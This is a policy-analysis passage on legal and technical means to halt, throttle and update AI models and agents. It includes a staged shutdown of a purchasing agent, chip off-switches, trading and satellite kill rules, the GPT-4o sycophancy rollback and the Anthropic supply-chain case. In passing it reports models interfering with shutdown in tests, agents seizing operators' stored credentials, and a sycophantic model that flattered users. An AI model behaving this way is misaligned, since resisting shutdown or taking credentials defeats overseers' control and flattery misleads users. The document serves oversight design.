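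The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the June 2026 export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models invites political misuse. The government published no criteria and did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though the same technique for bypassing safeguards reportedly worked on it. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration. R Street warns that any later administration could use the same tool against any company that became inconvenient.

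H.R. 9917 would meet part of this objection, because it lists triggers, provides for an appeal and requires a report to Congress. But it would not require the Secretary to treat similar incidents alike or to publish reasons. Those who favour a statutory power mainly reply that governments will intervene anyway, using laws written for other purposes. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a fair and transparent statutory process.

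Perez proposes limits that go further than the bill's. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. There is a precedent in the Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue certain emergency orders lasting up to 60 days.

An expiry date matters because court review may not be enough. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a federal court blocked a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling as too broad. The Interior Department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that doing so was not contempt. A determined administration could do the same with a shutdown order, but if every order expired, it would at least have to produce evidence for each renewal.

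Stopping a model can harm its users. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. She expects careful buyers to respond by splitting work between suppliers and keeping the most capable American models out of critical operations. She would give a developer written notice and time to fix a fault, and would impose narrower restrictions before any general shutdown. That approach suits a newly discovered way around a safeguard, which the developer may be able to patch in days, but not the electricity agent, which could black out a city during the notice period.

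The bill takes too little account of these users when the Secretary orders a stop. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on technical capability, but the emergency power requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. The bill should require the Secretary to weigh the harm from stopping the model as well. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, which would make a justified stop less dangerous.

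Shutting down a model doesn't improve security if an equally capable one remains available elsewhere, because attackers can switch to it. The shutdown then mainly hurts legitimate users. Maldonado would therefore require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that open-weight and foreign models don't already offer the same capability. This is a good argument when the danger is that people will misuse the model, but it has little force when the model itself is malfunctioning, because other models don't make the electricity agent any safer.

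Even in cases of misuse, comparing models takes time that an emergency may not allow. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu considers the legislation necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm", and a government facing harm on that scale could reasonably stop a model before comparing it with others. A statute could let the first order last seven days without a comparison but require a comparison for any renewal. By then, independent testers could have tried the same attack on the main alternatives, and the government would have to justify keeping one model offline if the others were just as useful to an attacker.

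## Shutting a model down

The person who decides to stop an AI agent usually needs someone else to carry out the decision, often in more than one place. Halting an ordinary chatbot takes one action on the servers that run the model. An agent also has a program that passes the model's requests to outside services, and that program often runs on a different company's machines. If staff halt only the model or only the program, the other can keep running.

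### Six control points

Perez identifies six places where people can halt a running agent. He stresses that the list is not exhaustive and that its order is not a shutdown sequence.

| Control point | Usual holder | What a halt there stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer, or the cloud partner that hosts it | New output, for one customer or for everyone | Instructions the model has already issued |
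| Tool connections | Deployer | The agent's use of one service, such as email or payments | The agent's work through other services |
| Server running the agent program | Deployer or its cloud provider | The program and the steps it had planned | The model, for other users; jobs already handed to outside services; a copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Developer or cloud partner | Every request those machines handle | The agent program, including tool calls it has already sent |
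| Processors | Data centre operator; chip maker or regulator if the chips have a built-in control | All computing on those chips | The same model on other chips |
| Power supply | Data centre or electricity company | All equipment on that supply | Copies at other sites, and anything the agent has already sent out |

A developer can halt a model for one customer by refusing that customer's requests while the servers keep running for everyone else. Shutting down the servers cuts off every customer, but it works even if the software that distinguishes between customers has failed.

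Cutting a model's tool connections is often the best first step. A model that "sends" an email only writes a request, and a program with access to the email account sends the message. That program is conventional software, so revoking its access works whatever the model writes. The difficulty is finding every connection, since an agent that can no longer reach the purchasing system may still be able to email a supplier.

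Cutting the power is usually a poor way to shut a model down. It can corrupt the logs that investigators need, it takes down everything else on the same supply, and it does not undo messages or payments already sent.

The table leaves out a control point involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. Closing the store would have cut the agents off from one another, although each could have kept running. An operator therefore needs to identify the control points in its own system rather than rely on a standard list.

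Perez found that no law in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, or provides for shutting a model down at several points at once. The AI Kill Switch Act and California's vetoed SB 1047 also do not specify the order in which a firm should act.

### Stopping an agent that places orders

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The model runs on its developer's servers. The agent program runs on a server the manufacturer rents from a cloud company, and it can use the manufacturer's purchasing system, bank account and email. The agent misreads a stock file and starts ordering parts the factory doesn't need, placing 40 orders a minute at an average of €500 each.

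A buyer notices after 15 minutes. By then the agent has created 600 orders worth €300,000, and every further minute adds €20,000. Of the 600 orders, 120 are still waiting in the purchasing system, 330 have reached suppliers that have not yet accepted them, suppliers have accepted another 130, and the manufacturer has already paid for 20. A sensible sequence would be:

1. *Block new orders and payments.* Staff set the purchasing system to reject the agent's requests and freeze the 120 waiting orders. They also ask the bank to refuse its payments. This comes first because it stops the loss from growing.
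2. *Revoke the agent's credentials.* This closes routes that staff may have overlooked, such as email. They must also end any open sessions, because a program that has already logged in can sometimes keep working after a password change. Staff need a separate login of their own, or they will lock themselves out of the orders they have to cancel.
3. *Save the records.* Staff copy the program's memory, task list and logs to storage that the agent cannot alter. The developer keeps the exact version of the weights, safeguards and settings, so that nobody deletes them in a routine replacement.
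4. *Stop the program and its use of the model.* Staff shut down the program and turn off any automatic restart. The developer then refuses further requests from this agent, without affecting other customers.
5. *Deal with the orders already issued.* Staff cancel the frozen orders, withdraw those that suppliers have not accepted, negotiate over the rest and ask the bank to recall the 20 payments.
6. *Hand over to a fallback.* Buyers place urgent orders by hand, using a stock count that does not come from the agent. They can start as soon as the agent is blocked.
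7. *Confirm the halt.* Staff check the records of the purchasing system, the bank and the developer for any new activity by the agent. They keep checking until the latest scheduled task they know of would have run.

Taking these steps in a different sequence could make things worse. If the manufacturer first asked the developer to stop the model, the program could still send the 120 waiting orders, and it might switch to another model if someone had set it up to do so. If staff first switched off the program's server, they could lose the task list in its memory, which is the best record of what the agent was about to do. If they cancelled orders before blocking new ones, the agent might treat the cancellations as a shortage and order the parts again.

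If the agent is breaking into other companies' systems, staff should change the sequence and cut its network connection immediately. They should leave the machine switched on, because switching it off would erase the program's memory. They can save records once the agent can no longer reach anyone else.

A machinery standard that Perez cites similarly distinguishes cutting power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power. The ordering agent needs a controlled stop because its unfinished work matters more than the few minutes the program keeps running after staff have blocked its orders.

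For the ordering agent, a safe state, which the EU's AI Act leaves undefined, could mean that:

- nothing can place an order or make a payment with the agent's authority;
- staff have cancelled each of the 600 orders, deliberately kept it, or given it to a named person to resolve;
- the factory can still buy the parts it needs;
- the records are somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Simply cancelling everything would not meet this definition, because some of the 600 orders may be for parts the factory needs tomorrow.

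The manufacturer could have made the halt easier by delaying when each order became final. Perez proposes such delays for actions that are hard to undo. With a ten-minute hold on every order, only the 200 orders from the first five minutes would have left the purchasing system before the buyer noticed, and staff could have cancelled the other 400 internally. Legitimate orders would also leave ten minutes late, which hardly matters for machine parts but could matter a great deal for blood supplies. An operator could exempt urgent orders below a spending limit.

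This shutdown needs help from the developer, the cloud company and the bank. Perez found no law that obliges firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in a stop. The AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but those agreements cover what the provider needs to comply with the act. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, depended on a voluntary coalition of antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers that could not compel any member to act. Perez would require a shutdown plan, binding on every firm whose help is needed, before an agent goes into use. The plan should at least give the manufacturer a phone number for each firm that someone answers at night.

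### Measures short of a shutdown

The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, suit different faults.

*Throttling* suits harm that grows with volume. Slowing the ordering agent from 40 orders a minute to two would reduce the manufacturer's exposure from €20,000 a minute to €1,000 and give buyers some chance of checking each order. Throttling would not help against an agent that could do all its damage in one step, such as deleting a database.

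*Removing a capability* suits a fault in one function. The manufacturer could still let the agent compare prices and draft orders, but not submit them. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale after the June 2026 order, when it trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards and then restored access in stages. The weakness of this measure is that someone has to know which capability is causing the trouble and whether the agent can get the same result another way.

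*Suspending an account* suits misuse by one customer, because everyone else keeps the service. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider may warn a user who breaks the law, limit that user's functions, or suspend or end their service. Under a Chinese technical document from 2024, a provider suspends anyone who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Such clear triggers are easy to automate, but a determined user can open another account. Suspension is also the wrong remedy for a fault in the model itself, because other customers will run into the same problem.

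*Reverting to an older version* is useful when a fault appeared with an update, but not when the fault was there all along. The older version may lack later repairs, including patches for known ways around its safeguards, so staff need to check which problems would return.

Firms can combine these measures. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI continued developing Astra but, by Perez's account, paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited network and tool access.

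When nobody knows the cause of a fault, an operator should usually start with a broad shutdown and then restore functions one at a time. This is reasonable for the ordering agent because buyers can do its work by hand for a few days. A hospital that depends on an agent to schedule emergency care would need a working fallback first.

### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A shutdown mechanism must therefore not depend on the model's cooperation. An instruction to accept shutdown is useful, but the model may not follow it. If the model's credentials are revoked, a bank, for example, can refuse them whatever the model does. A recital of the AI Act recommends built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", and a shutdown mechanism should meet the same standard.

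The machines and passwords used for a shutdown need the same protection. An agent that finds an operator's stored credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, could also take those for the shutdown tool. Perez describes an industrial precedent from 2017, when investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

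Agents can also obey a stop command from the wrong person. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A separate system should check who sent a command and whether that person may give it. The check can be light for a pause and strict for anything harder to reverse. For example, any of the manufacturer's buyers could be allowed to freeze new orders, while deleting data would need approval from two people.

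### Off-switches in the processor

All these controls fail if the person running the machines refuses to stop. Some researchers therefore want to build the control into the processor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes adding thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to each AI chip. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs in order to work, such as routing data, and does so only while it has permission:

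1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

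In this design, the chip stops working if it receives no new licence. Petrie chose this because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected. The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, and the chip contains no secret key for a thief to extract. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

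The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 chip.

The design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, for instance by a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. It would work poorly for stopping a single agent in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work, but a chip could then also run for days after the authoriser refused to renew its licence. Each licence permits a set number of operations, not hours, so an owner could make it last longer by running the chip slowly. When the licence ran out, everything on the chip would stop, including other models and other customers' work. A developer can also use software to make permission expire for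 copies that customers run, but this gives weaker protection against tampering.

No chip with a hardware off-switch exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware controls on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari uses an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chip makers started today, the switches would become widespread between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and older chips would still lack them.

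One intermediate option is a version that Petrie earlier proposed in firmware, the low-level software on a chip. It would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack on a single weak point. Another is a RAND scheme, described by Ansari, in which a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance. This resembles a product that Intel already sells for unlocking chip features.

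The main risks are that a thief steals the secret keys and issues unlimited licences, or that someone destroys every copy of the keys, which would permanently stop all the chips that depend on them. Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several places, use different keys for different batches of chips, and require several parties to sign each licence. Requiring several signatures makes theft and abuse harder, but the chips stop if the signatories cannot agree. If every signatory had to approve, any one of them could halt the chips by doing nothing, so a majority rule would be safer for legitimate users.

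Ansari considers the concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement. A government that could switch off chips in other countries would have leverage that many states would refuse to accept. Proposals to share the authority between countries exist, but nobody has designed one in detail.

Ansari rates access control by cloud companies as deployable now, and cloud companies already use it widely. A customer can get around it by moving to a provider in another country or buying its own hardware. A law written today should therefore require mechanisms for halting a model at its tool connections and servers, which firms can already build, and leave shutdown switches in processors to a research programme.

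### Two existing duties to build in a stop

Drafters can learn from the rules on trading algorithms and satellites, which already require an operator to be able to stop something remotely.

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders at trading venues, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Better Regulation lists the current text as applicable since January 3, 2018, with no known changes.

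The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains in *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about the rule, that a firm may combine procedures and switches across separate computer systems instead of using one physical button. However, a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them immediately. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures where a sudden withdrawal could disrupt the market.

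The trading venue must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders. Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/584, reproduced in the FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, requires this when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

No. 22.1 of the international Radio Regulations requires satellites to have "devices to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" (remote control) whenever the regulations require them to stop transmitting. The rule appears in *Space services*, from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies.

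| | Trading algorithms | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must be able to stop | Any or all unexecuted orders | Radio emissions |
| Time allowed | "Immediately" | "Immediate" |
| Can the operator stop one part only? | Yes, by algorithm, trader, desk or client | The rule does not require it |
| Who acts if the operator cannot | The trading venue | Nobody |
| What continues after the stop | Trades already executed | The satellite's movement |

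The trading duty is the better model for the ordering agent because it requires the firm to be able to cancel orders already sent, not just stop the algorithm. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require the deployer to be able to cancel all pending actions, or any chosen group of them, with one decision. It would also require a record linking each action to a particular agent, which a shared credential like OpenAI's cannot provide. Like a trading venue, the bank or cloud host could cancel pending actions when the deployer was unable to.

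Article 12 does not cover trades that have already gone through, just as blocking the ordering agent does not reverse the 20 payments. Uniform enforcement has also proved difficult. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors, focusing on areas where their practices had diverged, including testing and the use of outside suppliers.

A stop required by the satellite rule can fail. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) reports that the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands in April 2010, but its communications equipment stayed on and could rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band. *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails* reported in May that its operator, Intelsat, had tried and failed to switch off the equipment from the ground. The satellite drifted past others for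 eight months, and their owners had to manoeuvre them to avoid interference. SpaceNews reported that the equipment shut down on December 17, when the batteries ran low.

*Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* reports that Intelsat then installed software that automatically shuts off a satellite's communications equipment if the satellite receives no specific commands from the ground for 21 days. A similar timer, set to minutes instead of weeks, could cut off an agent's tools when the agent loses contact with its supervisor.

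*Controlling Space Station Transmitters* (2010), guidance from the International Amateur Radio Union, recommends a command receiver that works independently of the satellite's main computer and can receive commands while the satellite is transmitting. It treats a timer as second best. The US rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Cessation of emissions*, is more flexible and accepts battery life, timing devices or ground command, as long as the method ensures that emissions stop. For an AI agent, a supervised command channel with a timer as backup would be safer than either alone.

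Both regimes require fast action but set no specific time limit. The IARU interprets "immediate" as a few minutes at most when a satellite interferes with a service that protects life or property, and a few hours in other cases. An AI rule could use a similar scale, with the shortest limit for agents that control medical equipment or power supplies.

A legal duty to include a shutdown device also does not guarantee that anyone builds one. In *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a circular to member states, the ITU warned that satellite designers might not be systematically including the required device for stopping transmissions. For amateur satellites, a further rule, No. 25.11, addresses part of the problem by requiring national authorities to ensure before launch that enough ground stations are in place to end harmful interference immediately. Under an equivalent rule for AI agents, every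 control point the operator relies on would need a working halt before the agent receives its first credential.

The IARU also recommends that a satellite's transmitter stay off until someone on the ground sends a command to restart it, even if the satellite loses and regains power. Cloud software often restarts a stopped program within seconds, because its designers assume that any stop is a fault. A law on AI shutdown should require a halted agent to stay halted until a named person decides to restart it.

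## Keeping a secure channel for updates

Restarting a halted agent without changing it would usually bring the fault back, so the developer needs a way to get a repair to every copy. Whoever runs a copy needs to know that the repair is genuine and does not break anything else.

### What a developer can change, and how fast

A developer can repair a deployed model in four places. The times below are rough estimates for a hosted service.

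| What changes | What the work involves | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Removing or narrowing an agent's access to a service | Minutes | The agent may reach the same result another way |
| System instructions | Editing the text that the model receives before every conversation | Minutes to hours | The model may not follow them |
| Classifiers | Adjusting a threshold, or training a new filter on examples of the fault | Minutes for a threshold, days or weeks for a filter | The filter also blocks legitimate requests |
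| Weights | Going back to an older file, or training a replacement | About a day to go back, weeks or months to replace | Behaviour unrelated to the fault may change too |

Developers therefore tend to contain a fault with instructions or a filter while they prepare new weights. These times don't apply when customers run the model themselves, because a repair has no effect until they install it.

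### A sound update

1. *Test.* Staff run the old and new versions on the same tasks. These should cover the fault itself, faults from earlier versions that might return, and a large amount of ordinary work.
2. *Sign.* The developer computes the new file's hash and signs it with a secret key. Each machine checks the signature before loading the file. The signed record also needs a version number and an expiry date, or an attacker could present an old version with a known weakness as the latest one.
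3. *Release to a small share of users.* Everyone else stays on the old version, which gives staff something to compare.
4. *Watch.* Staff compare complaints, refusals, classifier alerts and tool errors between the two groups.
5. *Extend or roll back.* Staff set the limits for a rollback before the release, when nobody yet has a launch to defend. Going back needs its own signed instruction, because machines should otherwise refuse older versions.
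6. *Record.* Staff add the new version, with its instructions and filters, to the session logs.

A signature proves who approved a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid malicious code in an update before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The developer should therefore keep the signing key away from the machines that build the update, and have a second person check each update before it is signed.

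How long staff should watch depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose it occurs in a share *p*₀ of sessions with the old version and *p*₁ with the new one. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing the increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they need about

$$n = 8.6 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

sessions with each version. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, a release to 1 percent of users produces 100,000. If complaints rise from 1 percent of sessions to 1.2 percent, staff need about 47,000 sessions and can notice within half a day. If a dangerous fault doubles from one session in 100,000 to two, they need 2.6 million. That takes 26 days at 1 percent of users, or under three days at 10 percent, with ten times as many people exposed each day. A short trial is therefore good at finding common faults, while the search for rare and severe ones has to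 happen mostly in testing.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline:

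| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a detailed account of the failure |

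The repair went reasonably well. The new instructions reduced much of the harm within hours, and OpenAI still had the old version to restore. It spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The failure was in the earlier decision to release the update. OpenAI had tested it on standard sets of tasks and with a small group of users, and got good results from both. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the good results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

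The trial with users was also a weak check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The trial then judged the model partly by the same ratings. A model that has learned to please people will do well when they rate it, so at least one measure in a trial should be independent of the training.

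A slower release might still have helped. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring after the full release to recognise the problem. If it had limited the update to 5 percent of users for those two days, the other 95 percent would never have received the faulty version, and the 25 million weekly users who did would probably have given staff enough feedback to judge it.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural faults, even when the evidence is testers' impressions. It also admitted that its release notes had contained too little information about what changed. Those notes matter most to customers who build on a model and must decide whether to accept the new version.

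### Customers who pin a version

Many business customers don't want a model to change without their agreement. They *pin* a version, so the host sends their requests to one dated version until they choose to move. A bank that has checked a model's answers on 5,000 loan files has evidence about that version only. With ordinary software it could retest just the parts that changed, but further training can alter a model's behaviour anywhere.

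A duty to install every update would burden customers that must retest and recertify each version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A customer that needed six weeks for each update would have spent 30 weeks of that year on this work. If the law also set a short deadline for installing updates, the customer would have to use a version it had not tested or stop using the model.

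Letting customers pin a version indefinitely is not acceptable either, since it keeps known faults in service. A workable rule would require the host to offer the old version for perhaps 90 days after releasing a new one, which leaves time for a six-week test and some repairs. The host would have to pay for hardware to run both. For a critical fault, the period would be much shorter, and a customer could stay on the old version only with the affected function switched off.

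The pin also has to cover more than the weights. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind received the file anyway, because their setting covered the main program but not its data files. A new classifier could similarly disrupt the use of a pinned model by blocking requests that a hospital makes every day. Customers with critical uses should be able to test a new classifier before it takes effect, except when it blocks an attack already under way.

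### What the law requires for medical devices and software

American medical device law addresses the testing problem by letting manufacturers get approval for planned changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can instead get a *predetermined change control plan* approved, and then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI recommends that a plan include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

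Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for new scanner models, provided that the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of scans. An AI developer could write a similar plan that allows it to retrain a classifier to block newly discovered attacks, as long as the classifier wrongly refuses no more than a stated share of ordinary requests. A plan would work badly for an entirely new model, because the developer can't describe in advance abilities that it discovers only after training. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider set out in the original one.

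Section 524B of the same American statute adds a duty to repair. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An applicant for clearance or approval must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the sale, and a list of the device's software components. The applicant must also make patches available on a reasonably justified regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

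The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies a wider version of this duty to most software and connected hardware sold in the EU.

| | Section 524B | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must supply updates | Manufacturer that applies for clearance or approval of a cyber device | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements |
| How fast | Regular cycle, or as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities | Without delay |
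| For how long | The section sets no fixed period | Generally at least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter |
| Who installs them | The section places no duty on hospitals | Automatic by default where applicable, but users can opt out or postpone |
| When it applies | Applications since March 29, 2023 | Main duties from December 11, 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely and, in most cases, free of charge. Its recitals exempt products for professional networks from automatic updating, especially in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. The act thus allows customers to pin a version. It excludes products that a manufacturer develops exclusively for defence or national security.

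Neither law would have required OpenAI to repair GPT-4o, because both concern weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and sycophancy isn't one. A duty to keep AI under control would have to cover harmful behaviour that nobody provoked. The EU act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. An AI developer can do that with a classifier, but new weights that repair a weakness may also change the model's answers to loan applications. Developers therefore have a good reason to prefer repairs outside the weights when they work.

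### A customer that fears its supplier

Both laws assume that customers want their supplier's updates, but the US Department of War had come to see its supplier's influence over the model as a danger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26 because the term would have removed its two limits on how the Department could use Claude. Hegseth made the supply-chain designation on March 3, and three days later the Department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

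At a hearing in California that month, a government lawyer worried that Anthropic would object to a military operation and then "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

In its April brief to the appeals court, Anthropic replied that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" for models on the Department's secure networks and could not send them unsanctioned updates. It said that any cleared Anthropic engineers given access would work under the Department's supervision. The company had also proposed contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. It argued that a saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms and stayed quiet.

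This addresses the fear of remote interference fairly well, but not the Department's further concern about what happens before delivery. Whoever trains a model influences what it will refuse to do, and a new version carries those refusals onto even the most isolated network. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that, according to the court's opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation then under way overseas. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that both it and its replacement will do the work.

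### How the appeals court ruled

On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it, deny its use or spy on it. Much of the case depended on whether "manipulate" implies bad intent.

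The majority held that it does not. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the ruling did not depend on a finding that Anthropic planned sabotage. The majority also rejected the company's free speech claim. By Stanciuc's account, it found that the Department had acted because of a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

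Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She relied on the same rules of interpretation and on the statute's history to conclude that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. In her view, the majority's definition makes any contractor a manipulator if it is willing and able to enforce limits the Department finds unreasonable.

The dissent's reading of the statute is more natural, since "otherwise manipulate" follows two phrases about deliberate harm, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The Department's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to Anthropic's brief, the Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and its chief negotiator wrote on March 4 that the two sides were "very close". But the majority is right that the way a developer trains a model can stop a military user from doing something,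 whatever the developer's motives.

The ruling may not last. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled against a parallel designation under another law, calling the government's record "slim" and finding unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic has asked the three judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive, which is suggestive but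 limited evidence for a forecast.

While the ruling stands, the Department could exclude a developer for keeping the ability to correct or restrict its models, even if a duty of control required the developer to keep that ability. A statute imposing such a duty should provide that compliance alone does not make a supplier a security risk.

### Updates that need the customer's approval

Anthropic's brief lists narrower measures that the Department could have used, including acceptance criteria for the model and operational controls for particular uses. A drafter could build on these by requiring two signatures for every update:

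- The developer signs the new version and supplies a list of what changed, including anything the model will newly refuse.
- The customer tests it on a separate system with no live operations, and adds its own signature if it is satisfied.
- The machines load only files that carry both signatures.
- The customer keeps the last approved version and can return to it without asking the developer.

The developer can't secretly change the model, and the customer can't modify the weights and still present them as the developer's version. If the developer can't see how the customer uses the model, the customer should also report faults and test results, with sensitive details removed. Otherwise the developer won't learn whether its repair worked.

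The customer's tests can measure ordinary refusals quite precisely. If a new version completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without an unexpected refusal, the customer can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such refusals on similar tasks is below 0.3 percent. But these tests would probably miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only on a certain date or when a certain place is mentioned. A customer worried about that has to examine how the developer trained the model, or use a second supplier for its most critical work.

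The right to approve updates also lets a customer delay them indefinitely. Three paragraphs added to the earlier example clause would limit the delay, again with illustrative figures:

> 5. A developer must be able to supply a signed repair for every version it supports. It must support each version for at least 90 days after releasing its replacement.
> 6. An operator may require its own approval before an update takes effect on the copies it runs, and the developer may not bypass that requirement.
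> 7. Within 72 hours of receiving a critical repair, the operator must install it, switch off the affected function, or explain to the regulator why it has done neither. A repair is critical only if it corrects a fault that could cause serious harm. A change to the permitted uses of the model is never critical.

The last sentence is meant for customers like the Department of War, which would otherwise suspect a developer of using an urgent repair to impose new restrictions. The Department would also want to give its explanations to an official with the right security clearance.

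Even so, this arrangement might not have prevented the dispute. The Department already tested and approved every version of Claude before using it in operations, and excluded the company anyway. Requiring two signatures limits who may change a model, but it can't make a developer build one it considers unsafe. A customer that needs a model without the developer's limits has to negotiate for it or buy from someone else.

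## Recalling a model

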